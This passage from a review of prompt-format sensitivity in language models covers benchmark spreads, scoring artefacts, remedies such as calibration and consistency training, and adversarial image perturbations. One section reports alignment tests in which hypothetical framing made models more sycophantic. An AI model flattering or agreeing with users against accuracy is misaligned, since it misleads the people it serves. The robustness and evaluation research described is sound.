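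Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The prompts were few-shot, meaning that they contained a few solved examples before the question. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread over all models and tasks was 7.5 points. The spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. For two models that were more expensive to run, they searched 320 formats per task:

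| Model | Median spread | A quarter of tasks had at least | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 points | 14.8 points | 56.2 points |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | 17.1 points | 29.2 points | 87.6 points |

The typical effect was therefore much smaller than the headline figures, which come from the worst task. The spread, or gap between the best and worst formats, also depends on the number of formats tested, since adding one can widen it but never narrow it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks.

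Some of the largest effects came from very small edits. In a task with four possible answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. If the four answers were equally common, guessing would score 25%, so the version with colons seems to have steered the model towards wrong answers. Only 11% to 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, depending on how Sclar and colleagues scored the answers.

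They also tested whether accuracy changes smoothly from one format to the next. For each of 24 tasks, they built 300 chains of three formats, each differing from the one before in a single feature, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice in a row. This happened in about 33% of chains, the rate expected for three numbers in random order. Some of this may be sampling noise, because each accuracy came from only 250 questions and most single changes had small effects. Still, the result gives a tester no reason to expect an untested format to score between two similar ones. Bishop and colleagues could make that inference for their alarm unit because they had proved its program monotonic.

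The prompt format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so someone who tested only one format could have been confident in the wrong conclusion.

Larger changes of layout had effects of a similar size. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. One version of GPT-4 solved 76% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, with plain-text prompts and 22% with JSON. GPT-3.5 did better with JSON, solving 60% against 40% for plain text. A newer version of GPT-4 solved between 83% and 87% in all four formats.

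He and colleagues also counted how often two formats produced identical responses. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, GPT-3.5 gave the same response to the Markdown and JSON versions only 16% of the time. Its answers probably matched more often than that. GPT-3.5 got about 50% of the questions right in Markdown and 60% in JSON, so even if its success in one format were unrelated to its success in the other, it would have been right in both on about 30% of questions. The 16% figure therefore seems to leave out responses that gave the same answer in different words.

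### The order of examples, options and premises

The order of the solved examples in a few-shot prompt carries no information about the question that follows, but it can affect how well a model answers. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that some orders brought models close to the best results of the time, while others left them at the level of guessing. This happened with models of all sizes, including the largest then available, and with different sets of examples. An order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another. According to *Order Matters* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the examples changed the accuracy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by tens of percentage points, and attributed this to the model relying too much on examples near the start.

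Four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so testing every order soon becomes impractical as examples are added. *Order Matters* separates the effect of choosing examples from that of ordering them, and notes that a strong set of examples often gives weak results in a poor order.

The order of answer options can also change a model's answer. A multiple-choice question with four options can appear in 24 orders, and a reliable model would pick the same option in each. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering the options significantly biased the model's choice. If a model favours a position, a benchmark with many correct answers in that position will overstate the model's accuracy.

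The order of premises can affect a model's performance even when the problem has no examples or options. If a puzzle states that A implies B, that B implies C and that A is true, C follows regardless of the order of the statements. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models nonetheless did best when the premises appeared in the order the solution uses them. Performance fell by more than 30% when solving the problem required going back and forth through the text. Order also affected performance on R-GSM, the paper's benchmark of reordered mathematical word problems.

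People also find some orders easier, but according to the paper, order affected the models much more. The paper lists the decoder design, the training objective and the training data as possible causes but does not choose between them. The decoder design could matter because it makes the model process an early premise without access to the later facts that make the premise useful.

### Brittlebench and newer models

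Most of the models in these experiments are now several years old. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They applied 15 perturbations, in four groups, to six multiple-choice benchmarks:

- Word-level changes introduce typing errors, delete common words such as "of", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
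- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds text, such as a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing uses another model, GPT-4o, to replace words, rearrange sentences or reword the question freely.

Not all of these changes are small. With the default settings, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and runs of up to ten spaces follow about one character in ten. The resulting question looks worse than most people's hasty typing, so the word-level results reflect heavy noise more than a single typo.

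Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to find it. To check this, they had GPT-5 compare 2,400 questions with versions altered by the four word-level changes most likely to alter the meaning. It found five failures, a preservation rate of 99.8%. Some of these changes had split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a small word that connected two quantities.

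Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 had accepted nearly everything, most of the other 6% were probably cases where an expert thought the question had lost something essential. If so, damaged questions could explain a noticeable part of the word-level drops. The experts and GPT-5 also saw the original beside the altered version, so they could recognise a garbled word more easily than a model that sees only the altered version.

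The next table gives accuracy on clean prompts and the points lost to the most damaging perturbation in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
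| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst cases within each group. The average loss over all six word-level changes was 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. Rewording by GPT-4o hardly affected most models and helped some of the Llama models, possibly because GPT-4o replaces unusual phrasing with standard phrasing. Padding hurt the open models, whose parameters anyone can download, more than the commercial ones. Ten quotation marks halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained slightly from added spaces or line breaks.

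The results therefore don't show that larger models are generally immune to perturbation, or that newer models are as fragile as older ones in every respect. The uncertainty is large because the effects differ between benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level drop runs from 4 to 17 points. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues treat its scores as a lower bound on its performance under perturbation. Both companies have since released newer models, and these figures are only a rough guide to how those behave.

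On average, models responded more gradually to noise than to single edits in FormatSpread. As Romanou and colleagues added more typing errors, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell fairly steadily. Adding more padding had irregular effects, with sharper drops for quotation marks. Combining two kinds of change could reduce accuracy much more than either alone. On MMLU, some pairs lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B by about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first. Testing each change separately therefore doesn't establish how large their combined effect could be.

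A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This counts any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Rank correlation shows how large the changes were. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, only slightly more disorder than one such swap. Quotation marks and line breaks reordered the models substantially, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

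Romanou and colleagues also tested two open models on HumanEval. Under word-level changes, the share of programs that worked fell from 37% to 1% for Qwen 3 32B and from 48% to 2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models had copied the broken words into their code, for example writing "i nt" for "int". These results are weak evidence about meaning-preserving changes, because a space that a reader of English can ignore may make a program invalid. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where this explanation doesn't apply, padding lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 65% to 20% and the Llama model's only from 54% to 49%.

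### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers, because questions that go from right to wrong may cancel questions that go from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore also look at each question separately. Let Y be 1 if the model answers question D correctly in version P, and 0 if it doesn't. The law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

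Here E_P[Y | D] is the fraction of versions of a question that the model gets right. The term Var_D(…) measures how much this fraction differs between questions, so it reflects their difficulty for the model. The term E_D[…] measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question, averaged over questions.

Suppose a test has two questions in ten versions each, and the model gets question A right in all ten and question B right in five. Then 15 of its 20 answers (75%) are right, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions have averages of 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from the overall average, so differences between questions contribute 0.25² = 0.0625. Correctness doesn't vary for A, and for B its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differences between versions of the same question contribute the average of 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125, or two thirds of the total variance.

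Romanou and colleagues call this fraction the brittleness score. It was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) came from the prompt. On the other four benchmarks, the variance came mainly from the difficulty of the questions.

The score can be about one half even when accuracy is the same for every version of the prompt. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 20 right in half the versions. If it gets exactly ten of those 20 right in each version, accuracy is always 90% and the spread is zero. Yet the total variance is 0.09, of which the prompt contributes 0.05, or 56%. This kind of instability matters to someone who depends on the answer to a particular question, though someone who wants to rank models can ignore it.

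The measured scores are upper bounds on the effect of the perturbations, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. If a model answers a question more or less at random, its answers will vary between versions even if the wording has no effect, and the formula attributes all that variation to the prompt. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) ran every prompt five times with different random seeds and obtained more than one answer in 42% of cases. Romanou and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.5 to a temperature of zero, which largely removes deliberate randomness, but rounding differences can still change the output when two options are almost equally likely.

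The score also depends on the chosen perturbations, since harsher ones would raise it for any model. It misses some instability because when a model replaces one wrong answer with another, correctness doesn't change, so the variance stays the same.

Xie and colleagues rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, then had one model respond and another grade every response on a scale up to 100. Grades varied less for instructions with higher average grades, and a linear fit explained 70% of the differences in variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of the relationship may result from the arithmetic of the grades. An average close to 100 leaves little room for variation, and a single failed version both lowers the average and increases the variation. Some rewrites were also deliberately vague, so a different response could have been appropriate.

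### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

A model can give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. If one prompt format makes this more likely than another, the scores will differ even when the answers are equally accurate. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring errors account for much of the reported sensitivity.

They tested seven models on six benchmarks in 12 templates and scored most of the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method doesn't have the model write anything and takes the listed option to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative method, the model writes a response, and another model is given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judges whether the two answers mean the same.

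With the conventional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points, so the best and worst templates were at most about 2.5 points apart. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge from another company gave nearly the same results.

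A scoring program can avoid the problem without being a language model. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a script that recognises equivalent formulas, and its scores were about as stable as the language-model judge's.

This is strong evidence that early spreads overstate the change in what a model can answer. The 76-point spread of LLaMA-2-13B also comes from comparing option probabilities, and the GPT-3.5 figures come from checking whether the response begins with the expected answer. With either method, a change in phrasing or in the probability of an option label could look like a loss of ability.

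Mehta measured one part of the problem directly. He put questions from seven benchmarks into five wrappers, templates that asked for the answer as plain text, as JSON, in labelled fields, between markers or after some reasoning. For each model he calculated the spread in accuracy, which he calls the Format Sensitivity Index, and the spread in the share of responses from which a script could extract an answer. The averages over the seven benchmarks were:

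| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in answers the script could extract |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22 points | 28 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

When Mehta asked Phi-4 for JSON without any markup, 85% of its responses began with code-block markup. The script could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the responses, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, accuracy was 0.82 points higher for each additional point in the share of responses with an extractable answer, after controlling for all three.

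Mehta also cut off every response after 24 tokens. This leaves little room for a response when the wrapper asks for reasoning before the answer, so the limit may have caused some of the failures. The four models differ in design as well as size, so the largest model's steadiness is only weak evidence that size helps.

Whether an answer that software can't read is an artefact depends on the use. The formatting failure is irrelevant to measuring Phi-4's knowledge of science, since a person could have read the answer. But if another program needs JSON and receives something else, the system has failed, regardless of the model's knowledge. For such a system, Mehta's accuracy figures are close to what matters.

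Some sensitivity remains after better scoring. Hua and colleagues had people check the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. On GPQA the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues present these numbers as evidence of stability. They are consistent with the small changes in average accuracy, because individual answers can change while the average hardly moves, as in the example with 100 questions. For the other 27% of questions, and 48% on GPQA, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others, though chance differences between runs may account for some of this.

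The objection also covers only part of the evidence. Hua and colleagues varied the instruction and the answer format but didn't add typing errors or padding. They used templates generated by GPT-4o. Romanou and colleagues likewise found that rewording by GPT-4o had little effect on most models.

Scoring problems probably affect *Brittlebench* too, because it accepts answers only inside a prescribed tag. On clean prompts, GPT-5 scored lower than Qwen 3 4B, a far smaller model, probably more because of missing tags or minimal reasoning than a lack of knowledge. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues retested typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces, leaving out questions from which they couldn't extract an answer. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. The same three changes had lowered accuracy by between 4.3 and 6.5 points in the main results.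 The comparison is approximate because the two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently and the omitted questions may have been harder than average. It suggests that scoring problems inflated the effect of noisy text on this model but didn't cause all of it.

Letting the model reason in writing before answering reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The perturbations also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

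### Agents and tests of alignment

Nearly all these measurements are of a single answer to a single question. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps by using other programs, depends on its earlier outputs as well as the user's instruction. Mehta notes that results may differ from those in his tests when a model uses tools over several turns. If 1% of an agent's requests to another program are unreadable, and failures are independent, 18% of tasks with 20 requests will contain at least one unreadable request. Some of these tasks may still succeed, because an agent that receives an error message may be able to correct the request. The spread measured on single questions therefore can't replace a test of agents under reworded instructions.

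Alignment evaluations test properties other than correctness that matter for safety, such as honesty. A five-day project in mid-2026 examined whether rewording these tests changes their results. It tested 14 models for honesty, willingness to persuade people of harmful claims, and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typing errors to changes of tone and framing. The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times to compare the effect of rewording with ordinary variation between runs.

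The results were mostly noise. More capable models were not consistently steadier, and deeper changes did not consistently have larger effects than superficial ones. A variation that raised one model's score often lowered another's. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the same prompt did, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion. The project used only seven original prompts, and many scores were already close to the minimum or maximum, so these null results are too weak to show that alignment evaluations are robust to rewording.

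One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few older Llama models accounted for much of that difference. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the finding needs to be replicated. A hypothetical question may also reasonably call for a different response from a real one, in which case the framing changes the prompt's meaning as well as its wording.

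## Training and prompting methods that reduce sensitivity

Developers can try to reduce these swings by correcting a model's answer probabilities, combining its answers to several versions of a prompt, or training it further. A remedy may raise the average score, reduce the spread, or guarantee that no version in a stated set changes an answer, including versions that nobody ran. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. Suppose a model scores 60%, 70% and 80% on three versions of a test. Lifting the scores to 70%, 80% and 90% raises the average by 10 points but leaves the spread at 20, while bringing all three to 65% removes the spread but lowers the average.

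### Calibrating answer probabilities

A prompt's format can bias a model toward one answer whatever the question. Calibration estimates this bias and corrects for it. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues proposed a version that replaces the question with a placeholder such as "N/A" and adjusts the probabilities so that every answer to the placeholder is equally likely.

Calibration raised the accuracy of a model with 175 billion parameters from 61% to 86% when it sorted news articles by topic with four solved examples in the prompt. The standard deviation across different choices of examples fell from 10.9 to 1.3 points. When a smaller model classified questions, calibration raised its accuracy from 26% to 39%, but the standard deviation grew from 11.5 to 13.2 points.

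The placeholder can introduce a bias of its own, as *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out. If the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question and both are "N/A", the model may treat the identical texts as a match. Batch calibration estimates the bias from a group of real inputs instead:

score of answer y for input x = log p(y | x) − average of log p(y | x′) over all inputs x′ in the batch.

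Suppose a model labels four film reviews, the first two positive and the last two negative, and chooses "positive" when log p(positive) − log p(negative) is above zero. In one format the four differences are 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.0, so every label is right. Another format adds 1.2 to each difference, so the model labels all four reviews positive. The average difference is now 1.2, and subtracting it from each restores the original values.

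This works because the format shifted every review by the same amount. Subtraction can't correct for a format that pushes some reviews toward positive and others toward negative. The method also assumes that the answers in a batch are roughly balanced. If nine of ten reviews are positive, the average will be well above zero even without bias, and subtracting it can turn weakly positive reviews negative. A review's label also depends on the other reviews in its batch. Calibration needs no training and almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of possible answers.

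### Combining and rewriting prompts

A template ensemble runs the model on the same question in several formats and averages the probabilities of each answer. Five formats require five times as much computation, and one bad format can make the ensemble choose the wrong answer. With two possible answers, if four formats give the right one a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.49 and the ensemble picks the wrong answer. A majority vote would pick the right answer by four to one. Voting also works with commercial models that don't return probabilities.

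Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces random tokens in the prompt, measures how much the model's predictions vary, and lowers the scores of answers that vary a lot. It needs several runs per question.

An option that takes less compute is to rewrite the prompt once. Xie and colleagues found that performance was steadier when prompts used precise technical terms and stated explicitly what to do. They built a program that rewrites prompts this way and report that it reduced variance in code generation by up to 40.7%. However, making a request more specific can also change what the user asked for.

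### Training on equivalent prompts

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected data, can expose the model to the same questions in many formats. A consistency loss adds a penalty for giving different outputs. For two versions of a question with the same correct answer, a common form is

loss = −log p₁ − log p₂ + β · JS(P₁, P₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct answer, P₁ and P₂ are the full output distributions, and β sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Without the first two terms, a model could minimise the loss by giving the same wrong answer to both versions.

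Developers can also apply the penalty to the model's internal activations. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends it to the attention weights and to the small networks that follow attention. Wherever the penalty is applied, someone has to decide which prompts should produce the same response. For example, *Position* (2026), which argues for training on consistency directly, says the model should ignore a user's background when it is irrelevant to the task but still use it when it matters. If the training data wrongly treat two prompts as equivalent, the penalty teaches the model to ignore a difference that should change its answer.

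*RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models at least as consistent as much larger ones. It measures consistency by the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrases. Like the spread, this measure can miss changes in individual answers.

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models without giving them the correct answers. If more than half the versions of a question lead to the same answer, their method trains the model to give that answer to every version, and pulls its less confident responses towards its most confident ones. It skips questions without a majority. On 11 datasets, agreement between versions rose by 11.6% on average and F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by 8.9%. The standard deviation of F1 across formats fell by 3.3%, and it also fell in 66 of 80 tests on a dataset the model had not trained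 on. If the majority answer is wrong, the method trains the model to give that wrong answer more consistently.

### A comparison on 52 tasks

Researchers had mostly tested such remedies separately. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared them on the same 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two solved examples. For each task, they measured the spread over ten formats built from the same kinds of elements as FormatSpread's. They tested whether each method's average spread across the tasks was significantly smaller than the baseline's.

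| Method | Main cost | Average accuracy | Models with a significantly smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Access to probabilities | Higher on all 8 models | 6 of 8 |
| Template ensemble | Five runs per question | Lower | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Labelled data and training | Much higher | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy but did almost nothing to reduce the spread, which grew significantly on one model. It used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adding a consistency loss to fine-tuning on varied formats worsened both accuracy and spread. Sensitivity-aware decoding ranked last for answer quality, behind the baseline.

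The advantage of calibration depended on balanced answers. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that one answer was correct 90% of the time, batch calibration ranked below the uncalibrated baseline on average. New combinations of familiar format elements had little effect on the performance of fine-tuned models, but their accuracy fell below the baseline when they were trained on a general collection of instructions instead of the test tasks.

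Seleznyov and colleagues also found that accuracy varied more between formats when the model wrote its answer by greedy decoding than when they took the most probable option. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with option probabilities. Hua and colleagues had found written answers much steadier for the same model, but they had a language model judge the answers, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match after minor clean-up. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the disagreement.

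Calibration and averaging were not practical for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, so Seleznyov and colleagues tested majority voting on ten of the tasks. With ordinary prompts, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 to 19 for two of the small models. Some tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Voting reduced the average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that voting helps with short answers from a fixed list, but voting is harder to apply to essays or plans, where every response may be different.

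### Merging conflicting updates

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) investigated why training on many phrasings does so little to reduce sensitivity. At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter. Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each prompt template. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their length.

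Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, sets the smallest 20% of entries in each gradient to zero. For each parameter, it then adds the entries across templates and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. If three templates give +3, +2 and −4, the sum is +1, so the method averages +3 and +2 to get 2.5. Ordinary averaging would give 0.33. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random instead of by size.

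The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others. The thesis measures how much a model's score on a single question varies between templates, excluding questions the model never solves. It scores written answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. The table compares Prompt-TIES with plain averaging on the same training batches.

| Model | Parameters trained | Variance per question: averaging → Prompt-TIES | Gap between best and worst template: averaging → Prompt-TIES |
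|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | All | 0.119 → 0.067 | 32.5 → 29.0 points |
| Qwen3 0.6B | All | 0.111 → 0.056 | 19.2 → 18.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.034 → 0.026 | 21.6 → 19.9 points |
| Qwen3 8B | LoRA | 0.034 → 0.034 | 29.4 → 33.1 points |

On the two small models, the variance per question fell by roughly half, while average scores fell by less than a point. The gap between templates hardly changed. The variance per question can fall without narrowing this gap because the best template for one question is often not the best for another. Averaging over the whole dataset removes, on average, 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst templates. Picking the single best template therefore can't remove most of the sensitivity.

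The gain also depends on how the answers are scored. When Sadrieh had the models rank the listed options instead of writing an answer, the variance fell only from 0.170 to 0.151 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 for Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides instability that users would notice. That is reasonable for a system that writes its answers, but these small drops mean that the method mostly steadied what the models wrote and did little to steady their preference between options. The larger models differed in both size and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which difference weakened the effect.

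A consistency loss gave mixed results here too, producing the lowest variance of any method on Llama 3.1 8B but doing worse than single-template training on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it brought output distributions closer for familiar tasks and templates, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. Hejabi and colleagues found better transfer, but they used a different loss and based their scores on option probabilities. It is therefore unclear whether consistency training carries over to new tasks.

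Across all the training methods, the gap between the best and worst templates still averaged 34% to 57% of a model's average score. The thesis didn't test typing errors or models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Stable answers with unstable interactions

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models for changes that the final answer doesn't reveal. An interaction is the part of a model's score that a group of words contributes only when all of them are present. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. To measure their interaction, one masks words and computes

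I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)). For larger groups, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for every subset.

An answer can stay the same across templates while the contributions that produce it change. Suppose the four scores, in the order of the formula, are 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0 with one template and 2.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 0 with another. The score with both words present is 2.0 in each case, but the interaction is 1.5 with the first template and 0 with the second.

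When a change of format altered the answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable.

The instability shows that two templates can agree on the full question and disagree when some of its words are missing. For a tester, agreement on one question is therefore weak evidence of agreement on close variants of it. These figures don't prove that the model reasons differently in each format. The interactions add up to the output for any function, so their sum is not evidence of how a model works. However, Qin and colleagues also show that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the scores for all masked versions of a question, which makes the description more informative.

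To compare models, Qin and colleagues averaged the relative change in the large interactions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The scores ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest is high, since an interaction has to change by a factor of about 4.5 to score 1.27. Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Nearly all models fine-tuned to follow instructions were steadier than the base models they came from.
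- Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.
- Prompts with solved examples gave steadier results than prompts without them, and the first example usually helped most.

The evidence is strongest for solved examples, because the researchers tested the same model with and without them and changed nothing else. The other comparisons are between finished models that may also differ in their training. Qin and colleagues suggest that a changed format sends tokens to different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, but they don't test this explanation directly. A larger model isn't always less sensitive. Sadrieh cites work by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for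 the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133).

All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable. Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words remained highly unstable. Larger or better-tuned models may therefore still be fragile on questions whose answer depends on many conditions, though the study doesn't measure accuracy on such questions separately.

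### What a guarantee would require

None of these experiments guarantees low sensitivity. A method may reduce the spread in performance across ten tested prompt formats, but the model may still do worse on an eleventh. A consistency loss penalises differences during training but does not limit how large the remaining differences can be.

Averaging over versions of a prompt can guarantee a consistent result when the list of versions is short and complete. For example, a program can run a multiple-choice question with its four options in all 24 orders and average the probability of each option. The result is then the same, apart from rounding, whichever order the user supplied. This method requires 24 runs per question and removes sensitivity only to the order of the options, and it may give the same wrong answer for every order.

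A developer who controls the template can remove variation in format simply by always using the same one, but users will still word their questions differently, and nobody can list every harmless rewording. Guaranteeing stable outputs over larger sets of inputs requires other methods, such as training with a limit on the Lipschitz constant or randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the model's outputs on randomly altered inputs.

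## Adversarial perturbations and Lipschitz bounds for networks

A guarantee has to hold for the worst input in a set, but random tests can miss that input even when it is very close to a tested one. Image classifiers are the best-known example. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny, deliberately computed changes to an image's pixels, which a person would hardly notice, could make a neural network mislabel the image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

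Newer designs have the same weakness. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. It labelled 91% of the unaltered images correctly. They then ran attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, less than 1% of the range from darkest to brightest. One attack, PGD, repeatedly shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. Four such steps lowered accuracy to 27%, and a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack lowered it to 2%.

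### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier scores a 64 by 64 grey image by taking a weighted sum of its 4,096 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Each change adds 0.0002 to the score, so together they add 4,096 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.82.

If the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the effects cancel. The standard deviation of the total is √4,096 × 0.0002 = 0.013, 64 times smaller than the total when all the effects add up. Both altered images are equally far from the original, since every pixel has changed by 0.01, and they differ only in which pixels increase and which decrease.

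Suppose the label changes when the score rises by 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights needs to change each pixel by only 0.0012. Random changes of 0.01 per pixel, eight times as large, have about a 3 in 10¹⁵ chance of raising the score that far. A tester who tried a billion random patterns would almost certainly find no failure and could easily conclude that the classifier is stable.

The factor of 64 is the square root of the number of inputs. It would be 1 with one input and 1,000 with a million, so the gap between worst-case and typical sensitivity grows with the number of inputs. Over a small enough region, a real network behaves almost like a weighted sum whose weights are given by the network's gradient at the current image. An attack such as PGD recomputes this gradient after each step.

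The Lipschitz constant of this score depends on how one measures the change to the image. If the distance is the largest change in any pixel, the constant is 4,096 × 0.02 ≈ 82. If it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the constant is 64 × 0.02 = 1.28. The attacker's image is 0.64 away in Euclidean distance, so the largest possible change in the score is again 1.28 × 0.64 ≈ 0.82. The attack reaches this limit, while random changes stay far below it. A guarantee has to cover the worst direction, so the Lipschitz constant describes that direction and may be a poor guide to the effect of ordinary noise.

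### Multiplying the layers' constants

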